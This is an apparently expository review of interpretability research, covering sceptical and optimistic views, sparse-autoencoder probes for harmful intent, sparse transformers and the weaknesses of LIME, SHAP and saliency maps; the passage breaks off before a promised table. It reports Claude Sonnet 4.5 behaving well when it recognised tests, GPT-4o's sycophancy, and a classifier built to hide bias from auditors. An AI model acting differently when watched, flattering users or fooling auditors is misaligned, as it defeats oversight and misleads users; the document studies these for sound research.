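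Capability is easier to measure than understanding. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Using METR's data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, whose weights are not public. There is no comparable number for understanding. Cammarata's clearest progress since 2023 is on GPT-2 XL, an old and small model. Testing the first claim would require comparing how well researchers understand the best models of 2026 with how well they understood the best models of 2023 at the time. Nobody can make that comparison without an agreed measure, so the claim is plausible but rests on expert judgement.

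### Compressing a terabyte into a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the second, more ambitious claim in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that researchers who try to explain a model neuron by neuron have misunderstood what kind of thing it is. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, is not sceptical about the dangers of AI.

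Their argument starts with the difference in size between a model and an explanation of it. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while an explanation that fits in a person's short-term memory takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, which is roughly a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, developers could presumably have built something much smaller instead. A short explanation must therefore omit things, and these tend to be the unusual cases that no simple rule covers. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that risks often arise in these cases.

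Some simple counting supports the first part of this. There are 2ⁿ possible files of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ files that are at least *k* bits shorter. If every file needs its own description, then

share of files that can be shortened by at least k bits < 1 / 2ᵏ⁻¹

For *k* = 20, this is less than one file in 500,000. Shrinking a terabyte to a kilobyte removes about eight trillion bits.

But the formula describes files picked at random, and trained weights are not random. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. If so, the file is probably much longer than a description of the behaviour needs to be.

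A long description isn't always hard to understand. Nobody could compress a telephone directory into a paragraph, but one sentence can explain how it works. Some of what a language model stores may be similar, because facts such as the capital of Texas take up space but aren't hard to understand.

People also rarely need to hold a whole explanation in their heads at once. If each page of a written explanation of a model summarised 100 more detailed pages, there would be 10 billion pages five levels below the first, but someone investigating one strange answer might need to read only six, one at each level. Engineers understand airliners in roughly this way.

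This works only if the parts of the model affect each other in a few identifiable ways, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that they do. They compare models to the weather, living things and human minds, where huge numbers of components interact through weak connections. A driver often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences affected the choice. The evidence from circuits is mixed on whether language models are like this. Arora and colleagues could follow much of how a model got from "Dallas" to "Austin", but subject-verb agreement involved far more connections than a person could trace.

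These objections are weaker against the point about unusual cases. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 99.9% of a model's answers, and 100 answers in every million are dangerous. The explanation is wrong about 1,000 answers in every million, so it could be wrong about all the dangerous ones. Its accuracy is therefore not enough to certify that the model is safe. The explanation might still help a developer find the cause of a failure that has already happened, because that doesn't require it to be complete.

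Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to try to understand models, but by studying patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists forecast the weather without following every molecule. They favour representation engineering, which finds a pattern associated with a trait such as honesty and strengthens or weakens it. This may well be useful for controlling a model, but as an explanation it has the same problem as the methods they criticise. A single pattern for honesty is also a drastic summary of a very large model, so it should miss unusual cases too.

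Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who later called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, works on interpretability and is more hopeful. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He argues that they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding.

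This is half right. Researchers can run a network on the same input a thousand times, changing one activation each time, which no biologist can do with a brain. But the steps that need explaining came from training, and nobody designed them. Potts accepts that current approaches may not be enough and treats the sceptics' argument as a reason to look for better approaches.

### What interpretability has been good for

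Someone can think a model could be understood and still doubt that trying is worth the money. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, an earlier forum post, complains that its writer had never seen anyone in industry use one well-known attribution method for images. The post concedes that such impressions are "not real arguments", and that most mechanistic interpretability research wasn't yet meant to be useful.

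Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from examples that the returns from more than a decade of work have been "roughly nonexistent". In 2021, researchers studying the language model BERT found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to a different dataset. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that performed one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

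These failures are serious, but the list is weaker evidence against mechanistic interpretability than it looks. It includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a model's output. They are an attribution method, so their failures are weak evidence about whether researchers can trace a network's computation. The essay's newsletter edition also opens by saying that Google DeepMind had deprioritised its work on mechanistic interpretability. The website version, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), says this only of sparse autoencoders, which are one method in the field.

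In one of the successes Potts lists, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method in 2013 to develop an image classifier that was among the best of its time. In another, researchers improved positional encodings, the numbers that give a language model each token's position in the text. By studying what models had learned, they found the limits of the original scheme and replaced it with ones that helped models handle much longer texts. More computing power alone would not have fixed the old encodings, so Potts uses this example against the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power always end up beating systems built on human insight.

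However, Potts calls this interpretability only "in a broad sense". If any careful study of a network counts, interpretability is bound to have been useful. Hendrycks and Hiscott are criticizing the narrower attempt to reverse-engineer neurons and circuits.

Potts largely agrees with them on safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and developers fixed it by changing its post-training and its standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used the model's circuits or activations to detect the problem early or to fix it. Potts writes that he still cannot point to a safety success story. The fault-finding exercise that Amodei described is only a partial exception, because the fault had been planted.

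If his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely mainly on large-scale adversarial testing of its behaviour for now. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise. This position is sensible, but it depends on future results.

### What developers tell everyone else

Scientists may learn more about models while the public learns less, because developers decide what to publish. The main evidence on disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. It scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators for what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 for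 the model and its release, and 36 for what happens afterwards.

The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of the 13 submitted reports about themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers collected public information with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

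| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | public information |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | companies' own reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 7 companies' reports, public information for 6 |

Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly advises caution about the fall from 58 to 41, because the criteria changed. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company used to get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to list the ones it optimised for in post-training.

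The set of companies also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the four newcomers' scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them the average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that scores depend mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency.

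None of the 100 indicators asks whether a developer can explain an output. IBM earned every point for what went into its model, even disclosing an estimated cost of $10 million, but this doesn't mean that it knows what the model's neurons do. Anthropic scored 46 overall and at most 3 of the 34 points for inputs, although it publishes some of the best-known research on what happens inside models. (The paper also prints 43 for Anthropic, but 46 matches its stated 11-point lead over OpenAI.)

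Disclosure and scientific understanding can move in opposite directions. Copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to hide their training data, and competition a reason to hide how much computing power they use. Neither stops a company from studying its own model, and revenue from a more valuable model can fund more research. Outsiders can also make progress despite limited disclosure if they have the weights. Alibaba's score of 26 was among the lowest, but it publishes the weights of its Qwen models, which Goodfire and inneratom-ai both used to study neurons.

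Secrecy about training still limits what outsiders can find out. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open-source AI. With the weights alone, a researcher can find a neuron that responds to both "pr" and Bengali text, but can't check which training examples caused this. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a high score comes from reasoning or from memory.

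## The views that put practical use or readable design first

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind now cares less about how much of a model people can understand than about whether partial understanding does something useful that a simpler method can't. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wants high-stakes decisions to rely on models that people can read from the start. She objects to building an opaque model first and trying to explain it later.

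### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. The team couldn't check directly whether the learned features were right, because nobody has a list of a model's true features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who reported the team's results in 2025, instead tested the features on a practical task, recognising when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful.

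The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is. It takes the activations *x* from one layer and adds them up with different weights:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training on labelled prompts sets the weights, and a high score marks a prompt as harmful. The rival probe also computed a weighted sum, but from *k* of the autoencoder's features instead of all the activations. With *k* = 1, it used a single feature, which a person might be able to understand.

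Both probes read layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The researchers trained them on 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are instructions that trick a model into complying. Some of the harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data.

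The linear probe did better on this test than probes restricted to a few autoencoder features. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones.

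Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations. Compared with a probe on the original activations, it scored less than 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, where it ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000. The autoencoder had evidently discarded some of the relevant information.

This is better evidence about whether autoencoders are useful than about whether they describe the model accurately. The model may not represent harmful intent with a few features, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could lose the comparison. But results on other tasks have been similar. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a peer-reviewed paper, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple baselines could match several of the autoencoders' apparent advantages. The two studies are not fully independent,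 since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE probes for PII detection* objects that such comparisons mostly use clean data that resembles the training data. That objection is weak against the DeepMind test, which deliberately used unfamiliar prompts.

The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in the training data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They fixed the data before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. An autoencoder may reveal patterns that nobody has thought to label, which a linear probe cannot look for. The winning probe detected information about harmful intent in Gemma's activations, but this is not an explanation, because the test did not show whether Gemma used that information.

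### The pragmatic programme

The team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it kept them as a tool. Its late 2025 paper, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argues more broadly that researchers should choose a proxy task, a measurable task on which success would be evidence of progress towards the real goal. It recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its chain of thought, and developing new methods only when those fail. The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" with autoencoders. It had worked on reducing the error in the rebuilt activations without knowing how small that error had to be for the features to be useful.

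Its main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic tested it for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and the measured rate unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers found a pattern *v* in the activations *h* that was associated with this awareness, and subtracted some of it while the model ran:

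h′ = h − αv

The measured rate rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones. This result is also closer to a safety success story than anything Potts could point to in August 2025. But the true rate could be higher than 8%, because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness, or lower, if the subtraction disturbed other behaviour.

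Useful tools like this may never be enough, even combined, to show that a model is safe. Suppose three monitors each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. If their misses are independent, only one dangerous output in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same outputs, one in 10 does. Proxy tasks can measure how often monitors miss failures that researchers know about, but not failures that nobody has thought of.

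Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in 2025, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda doubts that researchers will ever understand enough to give "robust guarantees".

Some critics think this gives up too early. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether a chosen metric improves. A commenter on the team's post argued that scientists often can't predict what a breakthrough will be good for. Newton could hardly have justified mechanics by listing its applications. The same commenter worried that much AI safety research no longer tries to solve the whole problem, though they considered the pragmatic programme more principled than most of it. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small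 improvements. That is a good reason to build the monitors, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a model that passes them is safe to deploy.

### Rudin's argument for simple models

Rudin would avoid this problem, at least for high-stakes decisions, by using a model that people can check directly. The argument has two premises.

One argument for readable models is that a perfect explanation of an opaque model would be equivalent to the model, so people could use the explanation and discard the original. An explanation that matches the model on 90% of decisions is wrong about the other 10%, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether it is one of those. On this view, an opaque model with an explanation is never the best choice if a readable model would do the job.

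This argument is stronger against a single explanation of a whole model than against explanations of single decisions. For example, the explanation "The model refused you because of your postcode" can be short and correct even if the model is enormous.

The other premise is that simple models are often about as accurate. Rudin considers it a myth that people must always give up accuracy to get interpretability. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced this model from Florida data:

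1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

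With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth including only if it improves accuracy on the training data by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, the list's rates of correct and mistaken predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. The list is also harder to use wrongly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

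COMPAS shows that secrecy is unnecessary more clearly than it shows that complexity is, because Rudin believes its formula would be readable if the company published it. Rudin's work on predicting electrical failures in New York is better evidence that complexity is unnecessary. Different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

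Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report the accuracy of the interpretable alternatives.

### How far the argument reaches language models

Rudin limits the second premise mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and prior arrests. Text is different because what a word contributes depends on the words around it. For example, nobody has found a short list of rules that a program could follow to summarise a contract.

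The premise still applies to some uses of language models. If a lender uses a chatbot to approve loans based on a table of incomes and debts, a short list of rules might work just as well. If it did, the lender would have to use the rules under Rudin's stronger proposal.

For tasks that require language, developers can try to make part of a large model readable. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced such a model, with 8 billion parameters. Its ordinary transformer layers feed into a layer of concepts drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and from a remainder that the named concepts don't cover.

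*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the company's technical paper, reports that the model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It also reports that adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and that the reduction didn't grow over a thousandfold range of computing power. If outsiders can confirm this, it extends Rudin's second premise to language models in a limited form. But only the model's last step is readable. A user could learn that a concept for lawsuits made the word "plaintiff" more likely, but not why that concept was active, which still depends on the ordinary layers.

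A commenter in a forum discussion of *Steerling-8B* also suggested that training the concepts to match human labels might make the model look interpretable without the labelled concepts causing its decisions. The concepts do affect the output, since their contributions add up to the score, but it is less certain that the unit labelled "lawsuits" represents only lawsuits.

### Networks with very few connections

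OpenAI researchers have made more of a network readable, though their method takes much more compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, the algorithm kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. When each neuron has only a few connections, a concept can't easily spread across many neurons, so it tends to stay in one place.

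The researchers then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

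They worked out three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. In this circuit, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

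Another circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a piece of text. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines the variable. When the name appears again, a second head uses that copy to find the definition and retrieve the type.

The third circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. Two open brackets in 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, so the model wrongly writes one.

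Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that long lists would cause this mistake. The lists did cause it, even in the full model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability. Extra opening brackets in a comment caused the opposite mistake. This is a small example, but the researchers predicted a failure by understanding the network, which optimists hope to do with larger models.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar capability. If cost rises in proportion, a $1 million training run would cost $100 million to $1 billion. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to build leading models this way. They would instead like to build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for the same kinds of circuit in more capable ordinary models.

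They also tried to connect the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside "bridges", which translate its activations into those of an ordinary model and back. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind of mark. The effect was weaker in a second example.

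### Attempts since 2025

A small circuit can do a task even if the model doesn't use that circuit. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work on short stories and found that sparse models did usually have smaller circuits. But Drori also invented a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

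In another test, the model had to complete sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged…" with "him". Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, but many of the circuits got almost none right. These circuits probably relied on a shortcut, such as choosing the opposite gender to the second name. Drori removed parts of the network by setting them to zero, and acknowledges that setting them to their average values, as OpenAI did, may give more faithful but larger circuits. The results are evidence against the method of searching for circuits rather than against sparse training.

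Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, and a language model wrote a rule for when that made a difference. They then put the weight back only where the rule applied. To pass, a rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on new text. About 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models had a rule that passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. That is a large improvement, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no such rule.

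Limiting how many neurons are active may be more efficient than limiting how many connections they have. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories with only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer active at a time. Given a description of a neuron, a language model correctly predicted whether a passage would activate it in 87% of cases, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. When the researchers cut the active neurons from 64 to 8, they had to make the layers only about 2.3 times wider to keep the error the same. However, the model has just five layers, and this trade-off might not hold in a much larger one.

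Korznikov and colleagues know which neurons this model uses, so they could also test sparse autoencoders against a known answer. The autoencoders' features scored 0.47 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders, which learn to imitate a layer's computation, scored 0.71.

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes larger weight-sparse models, with about 416 million parameters, trained on steps in formal mathematical proofs. Even the sparsest of them kept 10% of its weights, about 100 times the share kept in OpenAI's sparsest models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still describes it as difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters without losing interpretability.

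### The facts in dispute

Rudin, Nanda, Cammarata and Hendrycks want different things from explanations, but their advice also depends on facts that experiments can check:

- Do explanations fitted from outside find the real causes of an output? If they usually do, Rudin has less reason to insist on replacing opaque models.
- Do models report their own reasoning truthfully? The pragmatic programme recommends reading a model's chain of thought early on, which could mislead researchers if the text doesn't reflect what produced the answer.
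- Do accounts of a model's internal workings survive testing? Cammarata's optimism depends on this, and Drori's nonsense task shows how a convincing circuit can fail.
- Does any of this help developers foresee fabrications and other failures? Gao and colleagues managed it for brackets in a small model, while Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that it will work for the rare, dangerous failures of a large one.

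## Whether explanations fitted after the fact find the real causes

Most attribution methods intervene on the model by changing parts of the input, running the model again and recording what happens to the output. Their scores can still be low for a real cause or high for something the model doesn't use, because each score summarises the model's behaviour on many altered inputs and depends on how the method alters those inputs and averages the outputs.

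### LIME

LIME explains one prediction by fitting a simple model that imitates the original near that input. It needs only the model's outputs, so an outsider can use it without the weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input, for example by adding random noise to the numbers in a table or deleting words from a text.
2. Run the model on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
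4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the features, to the outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the last step as a search for the simple model *g* that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² πₓ(x′) + Ω(g)

*f* is the original model, each *x*′ is an altered copy, πₓ is the weight of each copy, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME's penalty counts the features that *g* uses.

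The importance scores depend on how far the copies are from the original. Suppose a medical model's risk score is the number of degrees between a patient's temperature and 37°C, and the patient has a temperature of 38°C. With copies at 37, 38 and 39 degrees, the risk scores are 0, 1 and 2, so the best straight line rises by 1 per degree. With copies at 33, 38 and 43 degrees, the risk scores are 4, 1 and 6, and the best line rises by only 0.2 per degree. Temperature now looks one-fifth as important, though the patient and the model are the same. The first slope is a good guide to the effect of a small change in temperature. The second is wrong for both fever and hypothermia because it combines the rise in risk above 37°C with the fall in risk below it.

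### Shapley values

SHAP, the other best-known method, uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The features are the team, and the winnings are the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes the calculation as starting with none of the feature values known and adding them one at a time. A feature's contribution is the change in the expected prediction when its turn comes. This depends on which features came before it, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

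φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *n* is the total number of features. *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley values are popular partly because of their mathematical properties. They always add up to the difference being explained, and a feature that never contributes gets a value of zero. Two features that contribute equally get equal values. If a model is a weighted sum of two other models, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. No other way of dividing the credit has all of these properties.

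The exact calculation takes a lot of computing, because 20 features can form over a million sets. SHAP's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore estimates the values from a sample of these sets. Slack and colleagues show that Kernel SHAP minimises the same expression as LIME, with weights and a penalty chosen to give Shapley values.

### One model with two sets of Shapley values

The formula does not define what it means for a feature to be unknown. The model still needs a number for every input, so someone has to decide what to fill in.

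The model *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ ignores its second input. In the data, both inputs are 1 in half the cases and both are 0 in the rest. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so there is 0.5 of credit to divide between the inputs.

If only *x*₂ = 1 is known, one approach averages the predictions over the cases in the data where *x*₂ is 1. In all of them *x*₁ is also 1, so the expected prediction is 1. The other approach intervenes by setting *x*₂ to 1 and drawing *x*₁ from all the data, regardless of *x*₂, so the expected prediction stays at 0.5.

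| What is known | Expected prediction, from cases seen in the data | Expected prediction, under intervention |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders. With the first approach, whichever input comes first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing:

φ₁ = ½ (0.5 + 0) = 0.25, φ₂ = ½ (0 + 0.5) = 0.25

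Under intervention, *x*₁ adds 0.5 in both orders and *x*₂ adds nothing in either:

φ₁ = ½ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, φ₂ = ½ (0 + 0) = 0

The literature calls the first kind conditional (or observational) Shapley values and the second kind interventional. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional values for debugging and finding mechanisms, and conditional values for measuring how well a feature predicts the output in the existing data. An auditor checking whether the model uses *x*₂ should get a value of 0. Someone guessing the model's output from *x*₂ alone has good reason to give it some credit, because in this data it reveals the output completely. Conditional values would credit income in the earlier loan example for the same reason.

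Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that intervention is the right way to drop a feature. They note that SHAP's theoretical justification called for conditional averages, but its software used interventional ones as an approximation. They consider other researchers' later attempts to improve that approximation a mistake. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) says that the differences between the options are "in no sense normative" and that the choice depends on what the explanation is for. That is true in general, but if the aim is to find what produced an output, conditional values can credit a feature that had no part in it.

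Interventional values have a different problem, also discussed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), because they depend on how the model behaves for unrealistic inputs. Suppose a second model is *g* = 11*x*₁ − 10*x*₂. Since the two inputs are always equal in the data, *g* gives the same outputs there as *f*, and its conditional values are the same 0.25 and 0.25. Its interventional values are 5.5 and −5. These scores correctly show that *g* uses both inputs, but they are large only because of inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data and for which *g* gives −10. Whether this matters depends on whether such inputs might occur after deployment.

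Users also can't always tell which kind of score they have. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites an earlier list of at least four different quantities that researchers have published as Shapley values, and urges every paper to state which one it computes.

Correlated features cause a further difficulty when developers retrain a model. The models *f* = *x*₁ and *h* = *x*₂ are equally accurate on this data, so chance may determine which one training produces. A faithful ranking must put *x*₁ first for *f* and *x*₂ first for *h*, so it can change when the model is retrained. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint by independent researchers, generalises this into a theorem that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A computer has checked the theorem's four-line core proof. The theorem matters to a regulator who wants one explanation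 for every version of a product, but it does not rule out a faithful explanation of one fixed model.

### Saliency maps and random weights

For images, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map. The simplest kind uses the gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

where *S* is the model's score for a class such as "bird". The gradient measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed very slightly. Unlike LIME, this requires access to the network itself.

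A gradient can be zero even for an input that mattered. Suppose the score equals *x* until *x* reaches 1, and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although the score would have been 0 instead of 1 if *x* had been 0. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *x̄*, such as a black image, to the actual input:

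IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full effect. Another variant, guided backpropagation, discards negative gradients during the backward pass through the network.

Many saliency maps look convincing because they outline the object the model has named. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. The researchers replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explained the original network should change.

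Plain gradient maps did change, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, hardly changed on any of the networks or datasets. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that highlights sharp boundaries without using a model.

Integrated gradients gave an ambiguous result. The shape of a bird was still visible in the map after several stages of randomisation. But when the researchers considered whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The method multiplies a gradient by the input, so the input image stays visible in the map even when the gradient is meaningless.

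In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. The networks memorised the wrong labels with over 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later work partly supports these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the task. It used images containing both a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. An ordinary photograph with one main object may be a poor test, since any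 method that highlights the object will look right whatever the weights are.

Passing a test of whether explanations change when the model's weights change is weak evidence that a method works. A method that used the weights to generate random dots would pass without explaining anything, because the dots would change with the weights. A clear failure is more informative, at least for the task tested.

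### A biased classifier that looks fair

Slack and colleagues imagined a company that sells a discriminatory classifier to a bank or court and wants explanations to mislead a regulator, who can run the classifier but not see inside it. LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of real records, which are often easy to tell from the originals because, for example, LIME's random noise can produce combinations of values that no real person has.

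The researchers built classifiers that combined a detector with two decision rules. The detector was trained to distinguish real records from altered ones. Records it classified as real went to a biased rule that used only race or gender, while the rest went to a harmless rule that used a feature unrelated to either. LIME fits its simple model almost entirely to altered copies, so its scores accurately described the harmless rule, which made no decisions about real people.

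The data covered 6,172 defendants from Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The table shows how often the disguise kept race or gender from being ranked as the most important feature in the explanation, when the harmless rule used one feature.

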